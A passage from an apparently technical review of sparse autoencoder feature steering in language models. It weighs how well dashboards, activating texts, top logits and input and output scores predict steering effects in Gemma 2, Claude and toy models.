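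In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered the same feature and 28 others and gave the model standard tests. They measured knowledge with MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) lists the features' labels, most of which concern prejudice, politics or neutrality. A few, such as "Asian food, cuisine, ingredients, restaurants", are less closely related to what the tests cover.

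The researchers first varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and found that, for all 29 features, the model kept most of its accuracy on the knowledge tests between −5 and 5. They then looked for changes in bias as the strength rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic reports these changes as percentages but appears to mean percentage points.

Many changes went in the direction the labels suggested. The feature for pro-life and anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. The left-wing feature also reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero. A feature for neutrality and another for balanced viewpoints tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in BBQ, and the one for balanced viewpoints did so without lowering the model's accuracy on the questions.

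Steering with the gender feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age bias. Steering with the pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature increased them by only 3.9%. The 3.9% change could be noise, because the researchers estimated each probability from ten samples per question.

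The gender result also shows how hard it is to predict the direction of a steering effect from a feature's label. Steering with "gender bias awareness" could plausibly make a model less biased, because people who are aware of a bias often try to correct for it. It could equally make the model bring up gender where it is irrelevant, which is how Anthropic explains the higher score. The texts that activate the feature fit both predictions. The automatic labels identify the topic of those texts, which doesn't determine whether the model will endorse something or argue against it.

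The researchers concluded that the contexts that activate a feature do not reliably predict the behaviour that results from steering it. They had chosen features by the contexts that activated them, and they saw no inherent reason why the effects of steering should match those contexts.

Prompting data in the paper's appendix complicate this conclusion. When the researchers told the unsteered model to generally support abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.45% when they told it to generally oppose abortion. The pattern isn't consistent, since an instruction to *strongly* support abortion rights gave 40.85%. Still, the pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers may not be a fault of the feature. These opinions often go together in American politics, and presumably also in the text the model learned from, so a person who knows this might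 have predicted the side effect from the label. There is no equally obvious explanation for the effect of gender awareness on age bias.

Steering can also have side effects on a model's abilities. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a single prompt to find features related to refusing requests. Clamping these features higher made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, as intended, but also lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The researchers found no refusals among its answers, so the scores didn't fall because the model was refusing the test questions. Reading texts about refusal would give no reason to expect this decline.

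Steering can also add behavior that the activating texts don't show. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. The abuse matches the activating texts. The self-criticism probably comes from other parts of the model responding to the abuse, and a feature's dashboard can't show how the rest of the model will respond.

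### An effect that follows from the text

To find out what steering does without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers need a broader measurement than a test of bias or a count of particular words. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used the SAE itself for this. They worked with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12. For each feature, the procedure was as follows:

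1. Add the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model writes 896 short passages of 32 tokens each. Collect passages from the model without steering as well.
2. Feed the finished passages back through the model as ordinary text, and run the SAE's encoder at every token.
3. Average each feature's activation over all tokens in each set of passages, and subtract:

y = mean of f(x) over steered text − mean of f(x) over unsteered text

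Here f(x) is the list of all feature activations at one token, so y has 16,384 entries. Each entry measures how much more or less active one feature is in the steered text. Because the encoder runs on the finished text, y measures what the model wrote, not the steering vector itself.

If dashboards perfectly predicted the effects of steering, steering with a feature would mainly increase that feature's activation on the resulting text. Steering with a wedding feature nearly did this. The feature's average activation rose by 2.35, and only a feature for wedding invitations and venues rose more, by 2.42. Features for marriage, female relatives and famous couples also rose.

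Feature 12904 is active on the names of months, but when Chalnev and colleagues steered with it, the model wrote the digits of years. None of the ten features that increased most was about months. They included features for the number two (1.38), a space before a number (1.31), the last digit of a year (0.98) and the digit zero (0.78).

A closer look at the activating texts explains this effect. The researchers saw that the feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next. At the token "January", the model has already read the month and is predicting the next token, so a feature that is active there can help it predict a year. Adding the feature at every token makes a year more likely even where no date has come before.

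A dashboard colours the token on which a feature is active, while steering changes the model's prediction of the *next* token. A reader who looked only at the coloured words would expect steering to promote months, but would have had a good chance of predicting years by looking at the words just after them. The same reasoning explains another example, a feature that is active on the word "say". Steering with it increased the activation of a feature for "Hello" and another for opening quotation marks, both of which naturally follow "say".

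Chalnev and colleagues describe the month feature as cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Steering with it produced the largest increase, 4.58, in a feature that is active on 45% of all tokens and has no clear meaning. Their measure, y, is a plain difference in average activation, so features that are active nearly everywhere can dominate the list even when they carry no information about the text's content.

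### A wrong label or a wrong prediction?

Ronge and colleagues found several features whose effects didn't match their labels, and in some of these cases the activating texts were a better guide. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". They gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin. When they steered the feature by −20, the model avoided the word and used alternatives such as "casket". This effect could be predicted from the feature's activation on "coffin" but not from its label.

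The same was true of a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on the word "exposure" in any context, including photography, and steering negatively with it made the model avoid the word when describing camera settings. In both cases the error came from the automatic label. What the feature actually activated on predicted the result well, and testing a few new sentences was enough to find this out.

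Other cases are harder to blame on the label. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon". When the researchers asked for an example of a bird, the unsteered model named a hummingbird and the steered model named the American robin. It gave the same answer at strengths of 2, 5 and 10. A feature for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. (How results change with strength is a subject in itself.)

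The tennis result may be weaker evidence than it seems. The model chose its words with some randomness, and the researchers used one fixed random seed throughout. If several sports were about equally likely, almost any small disturbance could have changed which one the model chose, even a disturbance unrelated to tennis. Repeating the prompt with many seeds, and with random vectors of the same length, would distinguish an effect of this particular feature from the effect of any small disturbance. The pigeon result is more persistent, since it remained after a fivefold increase in strength, but it still comes from one prompt.

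Labels are also a poor way to choose between similar features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the model's layers whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different tokens of the same passage and had different effects when steered. Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different labels, such as one about café culture and one about drinks. The researchers wrote ten terms for each label and measured how active all five features were on every term. The features weren't reliably most active on the terms written for them, so the finer distinctions in the labels had little value.

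The paper is a collection of examples, and its authors acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that even a few easily found failures should cause concern about a method meant to be safe enough for critical uses. That is a fair standard for a safety mechanism, but the examples don't establish how often someone who reads a dashboard carefully will be wrong.

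### No visible effect

Chalnev and colleagues also steered completions of "I think" toward nine topics by adding the decoder direction of a relevant feature. A language model rated each of 256 completions for relevance to the topic and coherence. They multiplied the two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the best result over a range of steering strengths.

| Topic | Best score in Gemma 2 2B | Best score in Gemma 2 9B |
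|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Wedding | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Conspiracy | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Love | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Christian | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Anger | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Want to die | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| French | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The unsteered 2B model scored 0.64 for coherence, so a method that always stayed on topic without harming the text would score about 0.64. The features scored less than half that, even on their best topics. A low score can mean that the model ignored the topic or that it discussed the topic incoherently, so the table alone doesn't show which features had no effect.

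The researchers report that steering the smaller model with the London feature's decoder direction never made it mention London, even at high strengths. A different vector added at the same layer did make the model write about London. The researchers had designed that vector to increase the London feature in the finished text, and its best score was 0.54. The 9B figure for London isn't comparable, because the SAE had no feature for London alone and the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

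A feature can also be very active on a prompt but have little influence on what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature on two prompts, one about a person's feelings and one about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The effect of ablating a feature had a correlation of only 0.12 with its activation, compared with 0.81 with its attribution. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five most influential but ranked 70th by activation.

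The low correlation was between how strongly features activated and how large their effects were. It didn't involve the content of the dashboards, so it supports a narrower claim than the one Ronge and colleagues cite it for, that a feature's activation pattern is a poor guide to its influence on the output. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the five features with the largest effects were about Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are the steps a person would use to reach the answer, Sacramento. In this example, the activating texts described well what the influential features contributed, but didn't help identify which of the active features were influential. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the features they found on some other prompts were less informative.

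### Scoring explanations by their effects

All of these comparisons rely on a person or a purpose-built test to decide whether an effect matches an explanation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, propose a way to automate the decision. Their intervention score measures how much easier it becomes to guess an explanation after reading text that the model wrote while they steered it:

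S = average of [ log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text) ]

Here z is the explanation, and p is the probability that a second language model, the scorer, assigns to it given the text. Suppose z is "words about reputation". If the scorer assigns this phrase a probability of 0.0001 after an ordinary passage and 0.0008 after a steered one, the pair contributes log 8, or about 2.1. If the steered text contains nothing related to the explanation, the pair contributes about zero.

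A strong enough push can get a high score just by making the model repeat one easily described word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength. They define strength by how much the push changes the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They do this because a push of the same length can have a large effect in one direction and almost none in another.

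They applied the score to SAE features at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The features scored higher than random ones, and the explanations scored higher than explanations assigned at random, so the score detects real effects. They then compared it with fuzzing, the label test that uses highlighted tokens, and found a slightly negative correlation. Features whose activations were harder to explain tended, if anything, to have effects that were easier to explain.

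The researchers wrote one set of explanations from the texts that activate each feature and scored it by fuzzing. They wrote another set from the effects of intervening and scored it by intervention. Features whose activating texts were easy to describe did not have effects that were easier to describe. This is not evidence that labels based on activating texts mislead people about steering, because the researchers did not give the first set intervention scores. Doing so would test the question directly.

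When Paulo and colleagues increased one feature, the model wrote words associated with reputation. The texts that activate this feature have no simple description, because it is active wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and many kinds of sentence can lead up to one. Its detection score was 0.6, when guessing would give about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, and Arad and colleagues later developed separate input and output scores to measure the distinction. Someone who discarded features with low label scores when choosing which to steer would probably discard this one, even though its effect is easy to describe.

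## Do some features detect input while others drive output?

A feature can be active on one set of words and promote another, as the reputation feature does. Arad and colleagues developed an input score and an output score to measure these two behaviors, and presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They call a feature with a high input score an input feature, and one with a high output score an output feature. They report that few features score highly on both, and they recommend steering with output features.

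### The input score

Both scores depend on the feature's 20 top logits. Arad and colleagues compute these much as a dashboard does, but first apply the model's final normalisation step to the decoder direction before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 texts from Neuronpedia on which the feature is strongly active, and find the most active token in each one. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the feature's list:

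S_in = (top-activating tokens that are in the list) / (all top-activating tokens)

Feature 9508, at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, is strongly active on the word "primary". Its five top logits are all forms of the same word, with different capitals and spacing, and its input score is 0.822, or 37/45. Most of the scores in the paper's examples are multiples of 1/45, so the researchers probably had 45 texts for most features and counted a token each time it came up. (If they had counted only distinct tokens, a list of 20 couldn't have produced 37 matches.)

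### The output score

The output score requires running the model:

1. Give the model the prompt "In my experience," and record the probability and rank of each listed token as the next token.
2. Run the prompt again, but raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation that any feature reaches in that run.
3. For each run, take the listed token with the best rank and compute P = (1 − r/|V|) · p, where r is its rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
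4. Subtract the result without the push from the result with it:

S_out = P(with push) − P(without push)

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B as 256,000 tokens. Suppose that, without the push, the best-ranked token in a feature's list is "hair", with rank 2,000 and probability 0.00003. With the push, "hair" has rank 1 and probability 0.62. Then:

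P(without push) = (1 − 2,000/256,000) × 0.00003 = 0.00002977

P(with push) = (1 − 1/256,000) × 0.62 = 0.6199976

S_out = 0.61997

The rank hardly matters. The weight is 0.999996 for rank 1, 0.9996 for rank 100, and 0.99 for rank 2,560. Tokens with much worse ranks have probabilities so close to zero that the weight can barely lower them. If a token has rank r and probability p, then r tokens have a probability of at least p, so r × p can't be more than 1. Multiplying p by the weight lowers it by r × p / |V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. Since |V| is 256,000, the reduction is at most 1/256,000, or about 0.000004.

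The output score is almost exactly the increase in the probability of the most likely token on the list. If steering also gave "Hair" a probability of 0.15, the score would still be 0.62. It would also be 0.62 if the model then repeated "hair" forever, because the score measures only one prediction, not whether the text makes sense.

Computing an output score takes about six seconds on one GPU, so scoring all 16,384 features of one SAE would take about 27 hours. Computing an input score takes almost no time because Neuronpedia has already computed the activations.

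### The pattern by depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features. The features came from public SAEs trained on the residual stream, each with about 16,000 features, so the sample covered about 0.6% of each SAE.

| Part of the model | Typical input score | Typical output score |
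|---|---|---|
| First half | High | Near zero |
| Middle, from about 50% to 66% of the depth | Low | Low |
| Last third | Near zero | Much higher |

The pattern was similar in both models. It fits the common view that a language model's early layers process the tokens already in the text and its late layers predict the next one. The researchers suggest that middle-layer features have intermediate roles, neither closely tied to the current token nor strongly promoting particular next tokens.

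The logit lens is often hard to interpret in early layers, so the near-zero output scores there could simply mean that the lists of top logits are meaningless. Arad and colleagues reply that many early lists make sense. One layer 0 feature is active on "He" and "She" and has "she", "It" and "we" among its top logits. A layer 1 feature is active on "cleared" and "clearing", and its top logits include forms of the same verb.

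A feature's top logits can make sense and still be a poor guide to what steering will do. Liu and colleagues point out that in shallow layers the top logits often repeat the tokens that activate the feature. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. An early residual stream vector still resembles the vector for the current token, so the unembedding matrix tends to return that token. The top logits for the "cleared" feature therefore reflect the current word. There is little reason to expect steering to make "cleared" the next word, so we should expect a low output score even if the feature has a real effect.

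### "Primary" and "hair"

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference by steering two features while Gemma 2 2B continues the words "She saw a". One, the "primary" feature from layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The other, feature 8827 from layer 22, has forms of "hair" as its top logits, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

| Steering strength | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
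|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman in the distance, dressed in black | A woman in the distance, dressed in black |
| Intermediate | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess |
| High | "School" over and over, with an occasional "primary" | "Hair" over and over |

At the intermediate strength, steering with the "hair" feature has the effect expected from its top logits, and the sentence still reads well. The researchers classify the "primary" feature as having no steering effect at low and medium strengths. They say that at high strength, the model writes as if the previous word had been "primary".

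This explanation fits the repeated "school", and the months feature similarly promoted years. So the "primary" feature does affect the output, but the affected word apparently isn't on its list. The teacher that appears at medium strength might also be an effect of steering, since teachers are associated with primary schools, but one continuation isn't enough to tell.

A reader who asked which word usually follows "primary" could have predicted "school".

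### Features with high scores on both

Arad and colleagues plot each feature's input score against its output score, and most features lie close to one axis or the other. The researchers call the few that score high on both "hybrid features". Steering with these tends to produce a token that goes with the top token, rather than the top token itself.

| Layer | Top logits are forms of | Input score | Output score | Word the model wrote |
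|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | 0.911 | 0.126 | been |
| 13 | enter | 0.778 | 0.387 | into |
| 17 | long | 0.867 | 0.354 | term |
| 18 | contact | 0.867 | 0.215 | lenses |
| 20 | mission | 0.867 | 0.299 | statement |

Each word in the last column is also in the feature's list of 20 tokens, but further down. For example, "lenses" is in a list that is mostly "contact" in various languages and spellings. When the researchers steered with this feature, the model wrote "lenses" five times in one short sentence. Any token on the list counts toward the output score, so "lenses" counts as a success.

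The "contact" and "primary" features therefore seem to work in much the same way. Both make the model continue as if a particular word had just appeared. "Contact" counts as a hybrid and "primary" as a pure input feature largely because "lenses" was on the first feature's list and "school" apparently wasn't on the second's. Some features might change category if the lists were longer.

To check that companion words were a general pattern, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

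PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Suppose "contact" is one word in 10,000 and "lenses" is one in 100,000. By chance, the pair would occur once in a billion places. If it occurs once in a million, the ratio is 1,000 and the PMI is about 10. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as chance would predict.

The researchers computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each feature's top logit token and the tokens that the steered model generated. PMI was much higher for features with input scores of at least 0.1, whatever their output scores, than for features with low input scores and high output scores. The latter group's average was negative, which the researchers attribute to the model writing the top token itself, since ordinary text rarely has the same word twice in a row. The result is only suggestive, because they had PMI values for just 100 to 200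 pairs per model, but it matches the examples. They conclude that hybrid features, which score high on both measures, may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores.

### Does a high output score predict longer text?

The output score comes from a single next-token prediction, while people usually steer to change whole passages. Arad and colleagues therefore had the models add up to 20 tokens to each of 50 neutral openings, such as "Studies indicate that" and "Funny thing is,". They did this for every feature at 12 steering strengths between 0.2 and 20.

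Their measure, generation success, is the average number of tokens from the feature's list in each continuation. They excluded steering strengths that gave a value above 3, because early experiments suggested this was a reasonable limit for keeping the text coherent. Of the rest, they chose the one with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here Gemma 2 9B, predicts a text, and it usually rises as the text becomes incoherent. It is worse at detecting when a model is stuck on one word, because repetition is easy to predict, so the limit of 3 is also needed.

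| Features included | Generation success |
|---|---|
| All layers, no filter | About 0.5–0.6 |
| All layers, output score above 0.9 | About 1.1–1.4 |
| Later layers, no filter | About 0.8 |
| Later layers, highest output scores only | About 1.1–1.4 |

The model generated about one listed token for every two continuations without a filter, and more than one per continuation with the strictest filter. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from having fewer features.

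Output scores are higher in later layers, so the filter might only have been selecting late features. The last two rows test this. Restricting the sample to later layers (16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B model) raised generation success to about 0.8 and accounted for between a quarter and a half of the full gain. The rest came from choosing among late features by output score.

A much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised generation success by about 0.4. So for about 60% of randomly chosen features, even steering at ten times the strongest activation raised the probability of the best token in the top logits panel by less than one percentage point. The panel therefore did poorly as a list of what a feature will make the model write, which is how many readers interpret it.

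### How much the scores can establish

The input score measures whether a feature's activating tokens match its top logits, not whether its activating texts have a clear theme. For example, a feature might be most active on "curly", "blond" and "braided", while its top logits are all forms of "hair". Its input score would be zero because none of the activating tokens is among the top logits. But the activating texts are plainly about hair, and a reader would correctly expect steering to produce more text about hair.

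Real features may well be like this. Neuronpedia has a page for a different hair feature, at layer 16 of the same model. One of its labels, "descriptions of hair types and styles", comes from a method that uses only activating texts, and all ten of its top logits are forms of "hair" or words built from it. The texts and the logits are both about hair, whatever the feature's input score is. So an input score of zero for the layer 22 feature isn't evidence that its activating texts would have misled anyone. Arad and colleagues conclude that input activations do little to predict which features are good for steering, but their scores don't test whether a person could predict the effect from the texts.

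The generation experiment has a different limitation, because the output score and generation success use the same list of tokens. If a push makes "hair" the most likely next token after one prompt, we should expect "hair" to appear more often after other prompts. The result wasn't guaranteed, since the longer test used different strengths and 49 of its 50 openings were new. But it mainly shows that a short test of whether a feature promotes its top logits predicts a longer test of the same thing. If a feature reliably made the model write about schools, neither test would count that effect unless the feature's list included a school word.

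The shared list also affects the examples of features that seem to do nothing. The appendix shows ordinary text for features about engineers, machines and exposure, which all have output scores of 0. But the researchers generated that text at a strength of 0.2, the weakest they tried, probably because their rule rewards listed tokens and a stronger push gains nothing when a feature never produces any. Their examples of output features used strengths from 1.6 to 6, so the appendix doesn't show what the seemingly inactive features would have done at similar strengths.

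The researchers also ran an independent test on the steering benchmark AxBench, with a language model as judge, so their evidence for the output score doesn't come entirely from the shared list.

A tidy list of top logits on a dashboard doesn't show that steering will produce those words. The list for "engineers" is as tidy as the list for "profile", a layer 19 feature with an output score of 0.73. Knowing a feature's layer helps predict the effect of steering, and running the model once helps more. In these models, a match between a feature's activating tokens and its top logits is a reason to expect steering to produce the words that usually come after the matching word, rather than more of the word itself.

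### Other models and other measures

Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only Gemma 2, only residual stream SAEs, and only one feature at a time. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six language models and three families of SAE, but only features tied to a single token. Ablating such a feature lowered the logit of its token in all of them. The feature's depth determined whether the effect spread through later layers or reached the output directly, which is broadly consistent with the Gemma pattern. But the feature for a given token could be necessary in one SAE family and redundant in another. A feature's role therefore depends partly on the SAE, and a score from one SAE may not apply to another SAE for the same model.

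A feature with a low output score can also have effects that ablation detects. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports an experiment on an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 15 of a Gemma 2 model. The researchers set each feature to zero at its most active token in texts from Neuronpedia and measured the change in predictions at every later position. For 14,565 features, or 89%, ablation had a substantial effect on at least one generated token. Some of this effect may be reconstruction error, because the procedure replaces the original vector with the SAE's output. Even so, the output score measures only the effect on the next token, while a feature may have most of its influence several tokens later.

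Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a measure that needs no token list. They amplify a feature and record the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. The measure can detect a push toward "school" as easily as one toward "primary". However, it doesn't show what the model will write about, and it can miss a push that replaces one confident prediction with another. The researchers applied it to SAEs of five designs, on Qwen 2.5 3B and the two Gemma models. In all three, many features produced changes close to zero.

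### Different words, related meanings

Liu and colleagues compared what activates a feature with what the feature promotes, without relying on the logit lens. They had a language model agent investigate 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B and write separate descriptions of each feature's inputs and outputs. The agent tested the input description on new prompts, including near misses. For the output description, it amplified the feature in texts where the feature was already active and recorded which logits rose and fell the most. It could revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds.

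Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features. A language model then classified how the two descriptions were related, and the researchers reviewed its classifications. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Relation | Features | Example of what activates the feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 63 (29.3%) | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
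| Different but connected concepts | 137 (63.7%) | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 15 (7.0%) | "Progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

For 70.7% of these features, the inputs and outputs had different meanings. This figure doesn't measure how often a dashboard would mislead people, because a reader who looked for likely continuations could guess many of the outputs. For example, a feature for trucks promotes "freight" and "loading", one for programme eligibility promotes "apply", and one for "get it right" promotes "first" and "attempt". Other outputs are much harder to guess, such as those of a layer 0 feature that is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting".

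The categories are also loose. A feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" is classified as having different input and output concepts, though many people would call them the same. When two of the researchers independently classified 40 features, they agreed on 70% of them. The figure of 7% for features with no established connection may be too low, because the agent's task included finding a connection, and a persistent search can link almost any two subjects.

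Early features change the output in ways that a person can describe, which complicates the idea that they mainly detect input. After the agent's revisions, output descriptions scored almost as well at layer 0 as at layer 24, with averages of 0.68 and 0.70. This score is the share of the total rise in the top logits that the description accounts for, minus a penalty for covering tokens whose logits fell. Before the revisions, the averages were 0.23 and 0.47, so the effects of early features were harder to identify at first. Because the score is a share of the total change, a feature that barely moves the logits can score as well as one that greatly changes the text.

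## Why can a feature with a clear dashboard do little when pushed?

Even a very strong push barely promoted any of the top logits for most of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled, and some of these features had clear dashboards. The SAE may be part of the reason, because it detects a feature with one vector and writes it with another, and it can spread one concept over several features. Later layers may also have little response to the push or counteract it, and a strong push can create internal states unlike any that the dashboard's texts produced.

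### Different vectors for reading and writing

When the cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction is 0.5, a push of one unit along the decoder direction moves the model's activation only 0.5 units along the direction that the encoder measures, and 0.87 units at right angles to it.

Suppose a feature's encoder row is (1, 0), its bias is zero, and its decoder direction is (0.5, 0.87). The feature is active whenever the first entry of the residual stream is positive. Suppose also that this happens in email subject lines, which therefore fill the dashboard, and that the second entry tracks formal language. Steering with a strength of 4 adds 2 to the first entry and about 3.5 to the second, so the model may write more formally without producing anything like an email.

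Training allows this because it fits the decoder direction to the activity that other features leave unexplained at the tokens where this feature is active. If subject lines tend to be formal and no other feature represents formality, the decoder direction will include some of it. (Statisticians would call formality an omitted variable.)

A low cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is often harmless, but the mismatch can be extreme. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a cluster of very rare features with almost the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors. On one input, 95% of them were active. Their dashboards would look much alike, but pushing each feature would add a different vector.

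### An audit with known concepts

In a real language model, nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare with an SAE's features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) therefore uses a small artificial model. The model compresses 32 numbers, each standing for a concept, into a vector with eight entries, and is trained to recover the original numbers from it. Each concept is absent 95% of the time. The model learned to represent only 22 of the 32 concepts.

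Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on these vectors. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature with the closest decoder direction and counted the concept as recovered if the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, was at least 0.90. This score says nothing about the encoder, so Bal also intervened on each matched feature:

- For ablation, Bal gave the model inputs that contained only the matching concept, set the feature to zero, and measured how far the concept's output fell.
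- For steering, Bal used inputs without the concept, forced the feature to a fixed value, and measured how far the concept's output rose.

In both tests, Bal divided the change in the intended output by the average change in the others. A ratio of 100 means the intervention was very specific, while a ratio near 1 means it affected all the outputs about equally.

Bal compared a well-trained SAE, which had four active features at a time, with a deliberately degraded one that had 13. Bal then repeated the experiment with reproducible training.

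| Result | Well-trained SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matched features never active on their concept | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: concepts recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: recovered, but feature never active | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Second run: median ablation ratio | 133.8 | 68.3 |

Bal calls a feature causally inert if it is never active when its concept is present. In the abstract, Bal reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 cosine similarity threshold were inert. That figure comes from the first run, where 17 of 22 matched features were inert, but the count includes matches below the threshold. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a similarity of 0.92. The 17% from the second run is a better estimate of the share of recovered features that were inert in the degraded SAE.

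Those inert features could still steer the model. For example, the model represented concepts 1 and 8 by nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.9998), and the well-trained SAE used one feature for both. Since the encoder can't output negative activations, the feature was active whenever concept 1 appeared and never when concept 8 did, so ablating it had no effect on concept 8. But when Bal steered with the feature's direction reversed, the output for concept 8 rose, with a steering ratio of 310.

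All five inert features in the second run came from opposite pairs like this, with steering ratios from 143 to 310. A dashboard for the shared feature would show only texts about concept 1, not that a negative push would produce concept 8. So the audit shows a gap between what a feature detects and what it can produce when pushed, but these are not examples of features that do little.

An error in the first version of the steering test could have hidden this. The matching step ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, but the test always pushed upwards. In a small model built to check the software, one matched feature pointed the opposite way, so when Bal pushed it upwards, the concept's output fell below zero. The model's output function replaces negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 and the feature wrongly seemed to have no effect. The software tests caught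 the mistake, and the steering function now requires the sign as an input.

The toy model is too simple to show how common any of this is in language models. Its concepts occur independently, Bal tested them one at a time, and only one step separates the SAE from the output. The second run used a single random seed for each SAE. Opposite pairs are an efficient way to fit 22 concepts into eight dimensions, so they may be less common in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

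Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven features passed, and one of them was never active on its concept. With so few features, the true rate of such failures could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 58%. The median ratios were 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so steering a typical feature changed the intended concept's words only about twice as much as the words for other concepts. These ratios suggest much less precise control than in the toy model, although Bal measured them differently.

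### Later layers may ignore a push or undo it

In the earlier bridge example, the model computed its logits immediately after the push. Suppose another layer comes in between and reads the residual stream by taking its dot product with (0.8, −0.6). The bridge feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), so each unit of push changes what this layer reads by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Even a large push would have no effect on this layer, although it could still affect the logits directly.

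A layer could also offset the push by writing in the opposite direction. If it removed three quarters of the added amount, a push of 3 would shrink to 0.75, and the logit for "bridge" would rise by 1.2 instead of 4.8.

There is good evidence that later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replacing a model's internal vectors with an SAE's reconstructions changed the next-token predictions significantly more than adding random changes that matched the reconstructions in properties such as the size of the error. Such differences in sensitivity may also be why Chalnev and colleagues' London feature failed while another vector at the same layer worked.

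A push can also do little because it comes at too late a layer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word, using prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". The model first represents the letter at the token "dog". By layer 17, attention (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens) has copied it to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to answer. Ablating features at "dog" after that layer has little effect. A feature there could still be active on exactly the right words and have a clear dashboard. Adding its decoder direction at every token might work better, since that would also change the end of the prompt.

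It is harder to show that later layers compensate for a push. Claude criticized itself when Templeton and colleagues steered it with the hatred feature, which looks like a kind of compensation, but it may have been responding to the racist remarks it had already written rather than to the push. Measuring the residual stream after each layer would help test for compensation, because a push should shrink from layer to layer if later layers compensate for it, and remain without changing much else if they don't respond to it.

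### One concept, several features

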